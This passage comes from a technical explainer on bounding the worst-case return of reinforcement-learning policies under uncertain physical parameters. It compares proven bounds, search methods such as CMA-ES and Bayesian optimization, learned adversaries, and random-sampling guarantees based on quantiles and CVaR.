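*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes parameter lifting as the state of the art for checking every member of a parametric family. The paper tightens the method's bounds by transforming the chain so that fewer of its transitions depend on the same parameter, and it removes several restrictions on the models the method can handle. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, parameter lifting doesn't need a limit on the slope, because it works directly with the transition probabilities. But those probabilities must be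 known, and dividing the range of each parameter into ten still produces a million pieces for six parameters.

### Bounds for neural networks and recorded data

Certification methods for neural networks can prove what a policy will do when its inputs change slightly. They compute lower and upper bounds layer by layer, ending with bounds on every output of the network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses such bounds to find every action that a small disturbance of the observations might make the policy choose. Its Greedy Worst-Case Reward is the reward from an episode in which the agent always takes whichever of these actions the policy rates lowest.

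This computation takes time proportional to the length of the episode, but its result isn't a lower bound on the return. An action that looks only slightly bad now may lead to a much worse position, and the greedy rule doesn't search for such sequences. The certified limits also concern the policy's response to false observations. A bound over frictions and masses would need similar limits on the simulator's next states at every step, and those limits would tend to widen over the episode.

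Sometimes the evaluator has no simulator at all, only recorded transitions from the nominal environment. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the worst case from such data when the adversary can multiply or divide the probability of each next state by at most a factor Λ. The inner minimum is then

(1/Λ) · (average of v) + (1 − 1/Λ) · (average of v over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes).

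With Λ = 2, this gives equal weight to the ordinary average and the average over the worst third. For the wobbling robot, these averages are 3.8 and 1.6, so the result is 2.70, as shown in the last row of the table.

Bennett and colleagues call their bound sharp because it is the tightest that the nominal transition probabilities allow. Their method estimates the worst-case values and how often the policy would visit each state under the worst model. If some of these estimates are wrong, the bound may be looser but is still valid. The method also produces confidence intervals that are valid in large samples.

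However, the bound is sharp only for the chosen set. Because that set is rectangular, the bound may be far too pessimistic if the real uncertainty is a single friction value shared by all states. It may also be too optimistic, because the analyst chooses Λ and cannot learn from nominal-environment data how far a future environment will differ from the nominal one.

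## Does searching for the worst environment work better than sampling?

For most simulated robots, nobody can write down the transition probabilities or prove a limit on how fast the return changes as the environment changes, so an evaluator still has to run the policy. The evaluator can search for the worst environment by using the returns measured so far to choose which environment to test next, rather than fixing the list in advance.

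Searching for the worst environment is black-box minimization. The evaluator tries different parameter values x, measures a noisy average return for each, and looks for the x with the lowest J(x) without a formula for J. Like sampling, a search gives only an upper bound on the robust return, but the bound can be much tighter for the same number of episodes.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Take a policy whose return depends on 20 parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

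J(x) = 3,000 − 100 (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀).

The robust return is 1,000, which occurs when every parameter equals 1. Even with unlimited episodes, the lowest return among 1,000 random environments is typically about 1,600, because high and low parameter values average out, as they did in the slippery corridor. Only about one in 2.4 quintillion random environments has a return within 100 points of the worst.

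An evaluator who doesn't know the formula can still find the corner by changing one parameter at a time. They start in the middle of the set, where the return is 2,000, and test the first parameter at 0 and at 1. They keep the value with the lower return, which is 1,950, and then do the same for each of the other parameters. They reach the corner after 40 test environments.

The search works because the effect of each parameter doesn't depend on the others. It can find the worst value of each parameter separately, while a random draw has to be unfavorable in all 20 at once.

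Noise makes some of the choices wrong. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 500 and the evaluator runs 30 episodes at each limit, the wrong limit has the lower average about 22% of the time. With these settings, the search takes only 1,200 episodes and ends, on average, in an environment with a true return of about 1,440. With 750 episodes at each limit, or 30,000 in all, it reaches the exact corner more than 99% of the time. The same 30,000 episodes would cover 1,000 random environments with 30 episodes each.

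This search can miss the worst environment when parameters interact. Suppose a policy earns 0 when friction is in the lowest 5% of its range and torso mass is in the highest 5%, and 3,000 everywhere else. Starting from the middle of both ranges, the search changes friction alone, which doesn't affect the return, so it resets friction. The same happens with mass, and the search reports a lowest return of 3,000. Sampling a thousand environments at random would find the failure 92% of the time.

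Repeating the search from random starting points solves the problem in this example. Each restart has a 9.75% chance of success, because it succeeds if either parameter starts in its bad range, although the failure region covers only 0.25% of the set. For a 95% chance of success, the evaluator needs 30 restarts of four environments each, or 120 environments in total, compared with 1,197 for random sampling.

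The advantage of searching over sampling depends on how many starting points lead to the failure. If the failure occupies a small region in the interior of the search space and the return is flat around it, the search can't use the measured returns to find it. Restarts then help only if a starting point lands in that region, so the evaluator would do better to use every episode on a randomly drawn environment.

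### CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Hansen and Ostermeier described in 2001, moves all the parameters together. It maintains a normal distribution over environments, with mean m and covariance σ²C. The mean is the current guess at the worst environment, σ controls how widely the draws spread, and the matrix C controls the shape of the cloud they form. Each round, called a generation, has five steps:

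1. Draw a group of environments from the distribution. Redraw any that fall outside the uncertainty set, or move them to its boundary.
2. Run the policy in each one and rank them from the lowest average return to the highest.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the lower-return half, with the most weight on the lowest return.
4. Update C so that the directions that led to low returns become more likely. If the worst environments combined low friction with high mass, the cloud stretches along that diagonal.
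5. Adjust σ. If the recent moves of m point the same way, increase it; if they cancel out, reduce it.

The method uses only the ranking of the returns, so doubling every reward would not change the search. Because the search distribution adapts its shape, the method can follow interactions between parameters that a search varying one parameter at a time would miss. But if all the environments in a generation have about the same true return, noise determines their ranking and the distribution drifts at random.

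### Bayesian optimization

When episodes take a lot of time or money to run, an evaluator may want to learn more from each one. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the returns measured so far and uses it to choose the next test. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the return in every untested environment and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

Suppose friction is the only parameter, and before any tests the model predicts a return of 2,000 everywhere with a standard deviation of 500. It also assumes that the returns at two frictions a distance r apart have correlation

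ρ = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ expresses how quickly the return can change. The evaluator now measures 1,500 at one friction, with a standard error of 91. At a distance r from that friction, the updated prediction is

2,000 − 500wρ, with variance 500² (1 − wρ²),

where w = 500²/(500² + 91²) ≈ 0.97. A common rule is to test next where the prediction minus two standard deviations is lowest.

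| Distance from the tested friction | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,516 | 90 | 1,337 |
| 1.25 ℓ | 1,778 | 446 | 886 |
| 3 ℓ | 1,995 | 500 | 995 |

The lowest score is about 1.25 ℓ from the bad result, which is close enough for a low return to be plausible but far enough for a test to be informative.

The last column is a lower bound on the return only if the model's assumptions are right. A fall can lower the return by thousands of points within a small fraction of ℓ, and no measurement outside that narrow range would reveal it. The standard calculation also becomes slow with thousands of tested environments, so the method suits problems with few parameters and resource-intensive episodes.

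### CMA-ES against a grid in IWOCS

Zouitine and colleagues used both CMA-ES and a grid to find bad environments in their training method, IWOCS. CMA-ES ran for six generations of 100 environments. Across 11 tasks with two or three uncertain parameters, the average normalized worst-case score was 1.88 with CMA-ES and 2.04 with the grid, on a scale where M2TD3 scores 1. The grid variant scored higher on nine tasks and tied on one, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The gap was clearer on HalfCheetah with two parameters, where the worst measured return averaged about 3,020 with the grid and 1,810 with CMA-ES.

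The scores measure policies produced by several rounds of training, so we can't conclude from them that the grid finds worse environments. Zouitine and colleagues also tested the final policies on a grid, which may favor policies trained against grid points. A direct comparison would freeze one policy, give both searches the same number of episodes, and then measure the policy's return again in the environments they find.

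A grid is also hard to beat with so few parameters. With two, a ten-by-ten grid needs only 100 environments, while CMA-ES used 600. Zouitine and colleagues point out that the grid won't scale to sets with more parameters. CMA-ES could still run on those sets with 600 environments, but 600 might not be enough.

The search adds considerable computation. Training alone uses up the stated budget of 4 or 5 million steps, so the search episodes are extra. A full run of IWOCS took 36 to 48 hours, compared with 18 to 25 hours for ordinary training with the same number of training steps.

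### The worst environment moves when the policy changes

Zouitine and colleagues also list the worst environment found after each round of training. The values lie on a regular grid, so they appear to come from the grid variant. For the humanoid with uncertain torso and foot masses, all ten runs began with the same worst environment, which had both masses near the top of their ranges and a return of about 56,700. After one round of training against it, the search found a different worst environment in six of the ten runs. In four of those six, the foot mass went from near the top of its range to the bottom. The lowest return in the six runs rose to between 65,400 and 74,600.

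On Ant with three uncertain masses, the first search gave the same environment in all ten runs, and the second gave seven different ones. The results on HalfCheetah with two parameters were much more stable. The torso mass dropped from 0.79 to 0.1 in every run, and the friction stayed at 3.61.

In the four humanoid runs where the worst environment stayed the same, the table gives two different returns for the same policy in the same environment, for example 158,100 and 56,700. With a gap that large, one of the figures must be either very noisy or not a measured return.

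An environment that is worst for one policy may be harmless for another, so an evaluator who compares several policies needs a separate search for each. It is also worth running every policy in every environment the searches found, since this takes little extra work and each result is another valid upper bound on that policy's worst-case return.

Tanabe and colleagues found that the worst environment changed within a single training run. On HalfCheetah with uncertain friction, the friction that gave the lowest return alternated between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. M2TD3 tracks these changes with a network that predicts the return from the state, the action and the physical parameters. It moves its candidate parameters in the direction that lowers the predicted return fastest, which takes far fewer episodes than testing each candidate. In the middle of training, its candidates settled on frictions around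 0.5.

Searching with a network that predicts total reward may not find the true worst environment parameters. The search may be incomplete, the network may be poorly trained, and its predictions may differ from the actual total reward. An evaluator who uses such a network to pick environments still has to run the policy in them.

In the pendulum experiment with M2TD3, the measured worst case rose with the number of candidates, which suggests that one candidate is too few. The increase between one and ten candidates is about twice its standard error, while the increase between one and five is less clear. Replacing candidates that are rarely the worst of the group also seems to help. M2TD3 redraws them at random, and without this rule the result with five candidates fell from 822 to 541. These are training results from one task. A higher result means that the search led to a better policy,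 but it doesn't show how close the search came to the worst environment for any fixed policy.

### A weak search makes a policy look robust

If a search fails to find the environments where a policy does badly, the policy gets a high score. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, measured how much this can matter for attacks on a policy's observations. These attacks don't change the transition model, so the results don't estimate J_rob, but finding the strongest attack is difficult in the same way as finding the worst environment.

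They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds. Robust SARSA trains a network to predict the agent's return and looks for false observations that lower the prediction. SA-RL trains an attacking policy that outputs false observations directly. PA-AD trains an attacking policy to choose a harmful action, then finds a false observation that pushes the agent toward that action. The table shows the return under the strongest attacker of each kind for three of the agents on a walking task.

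| Agent's training method | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SA-Reg | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

An evaluator who used only SA-RL would report 4,701 for PA-ATLA, almost three times its return under Robust SARSA, and would rank it well above Advis. Advis ranks higher when the evaluation includes all three kinds of attack. The SA-RL result came from the strongest of 600 attackers, so even many attempts with one kind of search don't remove the need to try another.

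The best settings for an attack also depended on the agent. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six agents and selected the strongest 5% for each agent. These groups had little overlap. Settings tuned on one agent may therefore be weak against another, which would make the second agent look more robust than it is. But thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Running all the attacks on six methods took about 8,300 CPU-hours per task.

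Andam and colleagues then asked whether choosing settings at random could save some of that work. They trained Robust SARSA attackers with 7, 14, 28 or 56 random combinations, and none of these trials beat the full grid. But the grid had 432 attackers, so the comparison doesn't show that grids are more efficient. If each random combination has a 5% chance of being as strong as the top 5% of the grid, 7 combinations have a 30% chance of including such an attack, and 56 have a 94% chance. This fits their observation that random search approached the strongest grid attacks as they tried more combinations.

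The result of a search for bad environments, like the result of a search for attacks, means little without a description of the search. A found worst case is the worst environment that a stated search located, with its return measured again on fresh episodes. Remeasuring is especially important after an adaptive search, which tends to move toward environments that looked bad by chance. The found worst cases of two policies are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

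### Failures that give no warning

A search for the worst environment needs results that show when it is getting closer to a failure. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018 gave almost no such guidance, because it fell about once in 110,000 episodes and each episode was recorded only as a fall or no fall. They explain that the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the worst results so far, would have needed well over 300,000 episodes just to collect enough falls to learn from.

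Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from weaker agents. Earlier versions of the humanoid had fallen much more often, and the training records contained those falls. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew many starting poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

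This took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid agent, and 5 instead of 1,000 for the median driving agent. The time savings were smaller because the network also had to be trained, but the method was still about 61 times faster on the humanoid and 27 times faster on driving.

The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. If they aren't, the search may miss them. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training. The median agent fell after about 10,000 episodes, but one of the five never fell from any of those poses.

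The speedups may not carry over to frictions and masses, but the same idea could still help. Earlier versions of a policy probably fail over a wider range of physical parameters, so an evaluator could start looking for the final policy's failures in those regions. A continuous measure, such as how long the robot stays upright, would also give the search more information than a record of falls.

Uesato and colleagues suggest safeguarding their estimates of failure rates by also running random tests, and the same safeguard suits any search. If the evaluator splits the episodes equally between the search and random testing, the combined test needs at most about twice as many episodes as random testing alone, even if the search is useless.

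### Adversaries that act at every step

A learned adversary can also interfere during the episode. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies together with an adversary that pushes on the robot's body, using several value networks to stabilize training. For the final test, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. This is a stronger test than running each policy against the adversary from its own training, as RRLS does, because the new adversary can adapt to the finished policy.

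UACER had the highest return under this test on all four tasks, with five training runs each. On the walking task it earned 342, compared with 258 for the next best method, and on the hopping task 97 compared with 15. On the running task, the difference between 313 and 293 is small relative to the spread between runs. (The paper calls its ± values standard errors, but one of them is 107 ± 183 for five returns that cannot be negative. A standard error cannot exceed the mean in that case, so they are probably standard deviations.)

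These numbers measure performance under forces that vary over time, up to a chosen maximum. They don't measure how the policies would do on a floor that stays slippery for the whole episode. Wu and colleagues also varied the physical parameters without an adversary, but averaged the returns.

Static and time-varying tests can rank policies differently even when they vary the same physical parameters. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries that could shift three parameters by at most 0.001 per step, with each parameter's range scaled to length 1. An adversary could therefore cross the full range of one parameter in a 1,000-step episode. The researchers also tested the same policies on a static grid of 1,000 environments.

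One of their methods trains a version of M2TD3 against such a slow adversary and gives the policy the current parameters. It had the highest average score of the 12 methods against the moving adversary, 3.07 on a scale where M2TD3 scores 1. On the static grid it scored 0.39, below M2TD3. The static scores are noisy, but the reversal is clear on Ant, where the method scored 1.61 against the moving adversary and 0.10 on the grid.

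Zouitine and colleagues ask whether a poorly trained adversary might have made the policies look more robust than they are. They trained each adversary for five million steps, the same number as the policies, and report that it converged. This is reassuring, but it shows only that further training stopped helping that adversary. A different one might still have driven the policies' returns lower.

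A return measured against such an adversary can be above or below J_rob, depending on how well the adversary learned, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose the earlier walker, which could slip at push-off or trip at landing, normally earns 3,000. Its J_rob is then 2,900. A perfect adversary that changes the friction during the episode causes both faults and lowers the return to 2,800, while a badly trained one may cause neither and leave the return at 3,000.

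Training against the wrong kind of adversary can also hurt static performance. Tanabe and colleagues compared M3DDPG, which assumes the worst parameters at every step, with a version of M2TD3 built on the same base algorithm. M3DDPG had the lower static worst-case return in 17 of 19 tasks, which they attribute to an unnecessarily strong adversary.

If the uncertainty set is static, the evaluator can require the adversary to choose the parameters before the episode and keep them fixed. The expected return against the adversary is then a weighted average of returns in static environments, so it is an upper bound on J_rob even if the adversary learns badly.

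## What can a random sample of environments guarantee?

Random sampling can show how common bad environments are, which a search for them doesn't. If an evaluator draws the test environments independently from a fixed probability distribution, the lowest sampled return comes with a quantile guarantee that, with a stated confidence, at most a stated share of environments has a lower return.

### The sample-size bound

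Suppose first that the evaluator can measure each tested environment's expected return exactly, so that the sampled minimum equals J_low. Pick a share ε, such as 5%, and let t be the return that exactly that share of environments falls below. If J_low is at most t, no more than a share ε does worse than J_low. The statement can fail only if J_low is above t, which requires all N draws to miss the worst 5%. That happens with probability (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for missing a failure region. Keeping this probability at or below δ takes

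N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

environments, and the guarantee then holds with confidence 1 − δ.

Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived this bound for control systems in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, and Khargonekar and Tikku found it independently. It takes 59 random environments to be 95% confident that at most 5% of the set would give a return below the lowest one observed. Reducing that share to 1% takes 299 environments, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 2,995. For a sample of N environments, the share is ε = 1 − δ^(1/N), so at 95% confidence it is about 26% for 10 environments, 3% for 100, and 0.3% for 1,000.

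These shares allow for an unlucky sample. On average, only 1/(N + 1) of environments have a return below the lowest of N sampled returns, or 1.7% for N = 59, because a new environment is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest return of the N + 1.

Chen and Zhou show that the bound cannot be improved if returns vary continuously, but that it can be conservative if many environments have the same return. For example, Policy B earns 0 in 0.5% of environments and 3,000 in the rest. With 1,000 environments, the 0.3% statement is false only if the sample contains no failures, which happens 0.7% of the time, so the actual confidence is 99.3%.

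Nuclear engineers use the same rule, which they name after the statistician Wilks. According to the conference paper *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, analysts turned to small samples because their computer models of reactor accidents were too slow for full random simulation. They run the model 59 times with random inputs and use the highest result, such as a peak temperature, as an upper limit for the 95th percentile. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

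The limit tends to be well beyond the percentile it is meant to cover. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on a distribution whose 95th percentile is 1.645 and got an estimate of 2.313, about 41% too high. For a reactor, this error is on the safe side. In a robustness test, the lowest of 59 returns is also usually well below the 5% quantile, but it can still be far above the worst case.

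### A small share can hide a large loss

The bound does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters. An evaluator needs 299 environments to guarantee that at most 1% of environments do worse than the sampled minimum, whether the set has two parameters or two hundred. The guarantee limits how many environments do worse but not how much worse they do, so it is consistent with the slow convergence of the sampled minimum. For example, if 100 random environments all miss policy B's failures, the guarantee that at most 3% of environments do worse than 3,000 is correct, although the robust return is 0.

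The worst result in a random sample can be far below the proven upper limit. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues calculated how strongly disturbances can affect the pointing of a French satellite with long flexible arms (*Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC*, 2018). For one controller, the worst amplification in a random sample was 1.01, while a method that covers every model in the set gave a proven upper limit of 1.5. The true worst case lies between these numbers. For a larger version of the problem, the two numbers were 0.08 and 1.38. Chamanbaz and colleagues call the sampled figure "optimistic" and the proven one "pessimistic", and recommend using both.

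### Grids, reused environments and repeated tests

A grid has no such guarantee, because its points are not independent random draws. Suppose a Walker policy passes only when friction is within 0.02 of one of the ten grid values. It passes all 100 tests on a ten-by-ten grid but fails on about 91% of the uncertainty set. This policy is contrived, but the guarantee for random samples holds even for contrived policies. Replacing the grid with 100 random environments would take no more episodes and would support the 3% statement, though the evaluator would lose the grid's coverage of the corners.

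The environments must also be new to the policy. This requirement rests on the scenario approach, which engineers use to make decisions under uncertainty. They draw N random scenarios, choose the best decision that meets the requirements in all of them, and bound the share of unseen scenarios in which that decision fails.

For a fixed policy, the "decision" is a single number, the highest return that the policy achieves in every sampled environment. This is the sampled minimum. If the decision consists of n numbers and the problem is convex, the condition becomes

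Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

With one adjustable number (n = 1), this is the earlier bound. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives an explicit formula that requires about 1,900 scenarios for ten adjustable numbers, a 1% share and 95% confidence. The requirement grows because a decision with more adjustable numbers can fit the sampled scenarios more closely. A neural network policy has thousands of weights, and its training problem isn't convex, so this result gives no guarantee for the environments the policy was trained on. An evaluator can avoid the problem by freezing the policy and then testing it on newly drawn environments.

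Comparing policies weakens the guarantee much less. If six policies run in the same random environments, the sample could be unlucky for any of them. For all six guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator divides δ by six, which raises the number of environments needed for a 1% share from 299 to 477. For 100 policies, the number is 757.

Repeated testing needs a similar correction. Suppose a developer requires a policy to earn at least 1,500 in every sampled environment, and revises and retests the policy whenever it fails. With enough attempts, a bad policy will pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues analyze a family of schedules that limit this risk by enlarging the sample at each attempt. One schedule gives 95% confidence, over the whole process, that a policy that passes will fall below 1,500 in at most 1% of environments. It uses 350 fresh environments for the first test,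 488 for the second and 810 for the tenth.

### When the returns are only estimates

So far we have assumed that the returns are known exactly. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) also assumes this, applying the scenario approach to sampled decision processes whose transition probabilities are fully known. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends the guarantee to environments that the evaluator can observe only by running episodes.

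For each environment, they estimate every transition probability from recorded steps and put a confidence interval around it. The step-by-step calculation for rectangular sets then gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment. They set the intervals so that each environment's bound is valid with probability at least 99.99%, and they want 99% confidence in the final statement.

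With 300 test environments, the chance that all the limits are valid could be as low as 97%, which isn't enough. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow a few limits to be wrong and count those environments as if the policy had failed there. At most one of the 300 limits is wrong with probability 99.96%, which leaves a 0.96% allowance for an unlucky sample of environments. The formula then gives a share of about 2.2%, though the paper reports a slightly more conservative 2.7%. If the returns were known exactly, the share would be 1.5%.

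The same method lets the evaluator discard the k worst environments and certify the next-lowest performance. This raises the certified level, but also the share of environments where performance may fall below it.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested this on six problems with between 7 and about 81,000 states. They used 300 environments to train the policy and another 300 (150 for Firewire) to certify it, with up to a million episodes from each environment. They then drew 1,000 new environments and counted how often the policy did worse than the certified level.

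| Problem | Worst true performance in the test environments | Certified level | Fresh environments doing worse | After discarding 5 | After discarding 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone flight | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Firewire protocol (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
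| Betting game | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Chain (lower is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The guaranteed shares were 2.7%, 5.2% and 7.5% (5.5%, 10.3% and 14.6% for Firewire), and all 18 observed shares were below them. The observed shares are also close to those expected by chance. With 300 exactly known returns, the average share below the lowest is 0.3%, and below the sixth-lowest it is 2.0%. Most of the difference between 0.3% and 2.7% therefore comes from requiring 99% confidence. The certified levels are very close to the true ones, but a million episodes per environment is far more than a robotics benchmark can run.

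For a simulated robot, whose states are continuous, the evaluator could replace the calculated limit with a lower confidence limit on the average return. A simpler option is to apply the original bound to the noisy averages. With 1,000 random environments and the same number of episodes in each, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of new environments would produce a measured average below R_min. If the noise is symmetric, an environment whose true return is below R_min produces a measured average below R_min at least half the time, so at most 0.6% of environments can have a true return below R_min.

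Rare falls weaken this argument. If a policy falls in 0.5% of episodes and otherwise earns its full return, a 30-episode average is below the true mean only 14% of the time, so the factor is about seven instead of two. Noise also lowers R_min, which makes the guarantee less informative.

### Quantiles instead of the minimum

The argument for the minimum also works for the k-th lowest return. If at least k of the N draws come from the worst share ε of environments, then at most a share ε of all environments does worse than the k-th lowest return. The number of draws from the worst ε follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability ε, so the confidence in this bound is the probability that this number is at least k.

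Take the earlier policy with 20 uncertain parameters, each of which can lower the return by up to 100 points from a maximum of 3,000. An evaluator draws 1,000 environments uniformly and measures their returns exactly. At 95% confidence, the guarantees are:

| Reported return | Typical value | Share that may do worse |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 1,600 | 0.3% |
| 5th lowest | 1,670 | 0.9% |
| 10th lowest | 1,700 | 1.6% |
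| 39th lowest | 1,770 | 5.0% |

The evaluator must choose the row before seeing the returns, because choosing the most attractive row afterwards lowers the confidence.

The same counting gives a two-sided interval for the 5% quantile, which lies between the 37th-lowest and the 65th-lowest return with about 96% confidence. Here those returns are roughly 1,770 and 1,805. The interval requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of returns. The true quantile is about 1,790, and the robust return is 1,000.

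### CVaR over environments

A quantile doesn't reflect how low the returns below it are. CVaR accounts for this by averaging the returns in the worst fraction α of environments. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) define it over tasks, which correspond to environments here, and note that it becomes the mean when α is 1 and the minimum when α is 0.

They used it to test policies that adapt to each new task from experience. On a version of HalfCheetah in which body mass varied between tasks, their robust training method raised the CVaR over the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks from 1,072 to 1,259. It raised CVaR in all 18 of their comparisons but raised the mean in only five, so the choice of statistic again affects which method looks better. Their ± figures show the variation across 30 training runs, not the error from sampling 1,000 tasks.

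With α = 5% and 1,000 environments, the CVaR estimate is the average of the 50 lowest returns, which is about 1,730 for the policy with 20 parameters. Across repeated tests with new environments, this estimate would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with about 9 for the 5% quantile and about 40 for the minimum. The minimum tends to fall as the test grows, whereas the quantile and CVaR estimates have fixed targets and become more precise.

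The difference is much larger for rare failures. Suppose a policy earns 0 in 0.05% of environments and 3,000 elsewhere. A sample of 1,000 environments has a 61% chance of containing no failures, so the minimum may be 3,000 in one evaluation and 0 in the next. One failing environment lowers the estimated CVaR by only 60 points and doesn't change the 5% quantile. But an evaluator who reports only the quantile would not mention the failure even after finding it.

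The usual 95% interval for CVaR is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1,710 to 1,750 in the 20-parameter example. This interval is valid only if the average of the 50 lowest returns is approximately normal and the sample has not missed rare environments with much lower returns. If the policy in the previous paragraph earned −300,000 instead of 0 in its failing environments, its true CVaR would be about −30, but 61% of samples would still give an estimate of 3,000 with a standard error of zero.

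Knowing the lowest possible return limits this problem. After sampling 1,000 environments, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the set has returns below the sampled minimum. These environments make up at most 6% of the worst 5%, so they can lower the CVaR by at most 6% of the distance from the sampled minimum to the lowest possible return. If the sampled minimum is 1,600 and returns cannot be negative, that is at most 96 points, nearly five times the 20-point margin of the usual interval.

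Measurement noise biases both statistics. If each return in the 20-parameter example has a standard error of 91 points, the estimated quantile is about 48 points too low, the CVaR about 60, and the minimum about 100. As with the minimum, running more episodes in each environment or taking a fresh measurement of the lowest environments will reduce this bias, but testing more environments won't.

### Which distribution?

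A quantile guarantee depends on the distribution from which the evaluator draws environments, but an uncertainty set doesn't specify one. Bai, Tempo and Fu point out in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that the share of bad environments can be zero or 100%, depending on whether the distribution never selects them or selects only them. They call the probability "meaningless" unless there is some reasoning behind the choice of distribution.

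Even ordinary choices of test environments can reverse a ranking of policies. Walker's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 5.0. Suppose policy X earns 0 when the mass is below 0.5, policy Y earns 0 when it is above 4.0, and both earn 3,000 otherwise.

| Sampling of the torso mass | X fails in | Y fails in | 10% quantile of X | 10% quantile of Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 8% | 20% | 3,000 | 0 |
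| Uniform on a logarithmic scale | 41% | 6% | 0 | 3,000 |

Both policies have a robust return of 0 whether mass is sampled uniformly or log-uniformly. X has the better 10% quantile under uniform sampling, and Y has the better one under log-uniform sampling. Drawing more samples can't show which distribution is right.

Some results favor the uniform distribution. Bai and colleagues describe a theorem by Barmish and Lagoa about parameters that vary independently and symmetrically around their nominal values, with larger deviations never more likely than smaller ones. Among all such distributions, the uniform one gives the lowest probability of good performance, so it is a cautious choice. But the theorem requires the good environments to form a convex set symmetric around the nominal model, which Bai and colleagues say is generally untrue. They also prove that uniform sampling needs the fewest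 samples to get close to the worst value of every function with a given limit on its slope. Neither result determines whether to sample uniformly in mass or in the logarithm of mass, which are different distributions.

A guarantee for one distribution can carry over to another if the two are similar enough. If no environment is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, a share of at most ε becomes a share of at most cε. For Walker's torso mass, switching from uniform to logarithmic sampling makes the lowest masses 12.5 times as likely, so c = 12.5 and a guarantee of 0.3% from 1,000 uniform draws becomes 3.7%. With six independent parameters that each have this range, c is about 3.9 million, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

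An evaluator who can't decide between two distributions can toss a coin before each draw to choose one of them. Each distribution then supplies half of the draws on average, so c is at most 2 for either one. A thousand such draws guarantee a share of at most 0.6% under both distributions, however many parameters there are. This works for a short list of plausible distributions, but it doesn't help if any distribution is possible.

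### When is a share enough?

The objection is much weaker when real environments come from a distribution that the evaluator can sample. If a factory's robot arms differ slightly, the evaluator can test the policy on a random sample of arms and draw conclusions about the share on which it does badly. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly describe each sampled environment in their drone test as flying on a new day. If future days resemble the sampled ones, a policy that does badly in 2.7% of environments would do badly on about ten days a year.

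A quantile or CVaR can also be more useful than the worst case when some failures are unavoidable. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of medical treatments where no policy can rule out a fatal outcome, so every policy has the same worst case. In one of their simulations, an agent can cross a slippery bridge or take a longer, safer route. The amount of rain follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, so a worst case over every possible amount would include storms that almost never happen. A CVaR over the worst 1% of conditions still shows the advantage of the safer route.

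Such guarantees are inadequate against an adversary. If someone can choose the friction or load to make a robot fail, it doesn't matter that only 0.5% of environments are bad, because they can choose a bad one every time. The evaluator then needs a proven bound or, failing that, a thorough search.

Rare catastrophes are a problem even without an adversary. It takes about three million random environments to show, with 95% confidence, that at most one environment in a million is worse than the sampled minimum. A larger share may be tolerable for one robot but not for a fleet. If 10,000 robots work in independently drawn environments, a share of 0.3% allows an average of 30 failures. If they all work in the same environment, such as a city after an ice storm, the same share means a 0.3% chance that all 10,000 fail together.

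## Can the unseen worst case be extrapolated from the sampled returns?

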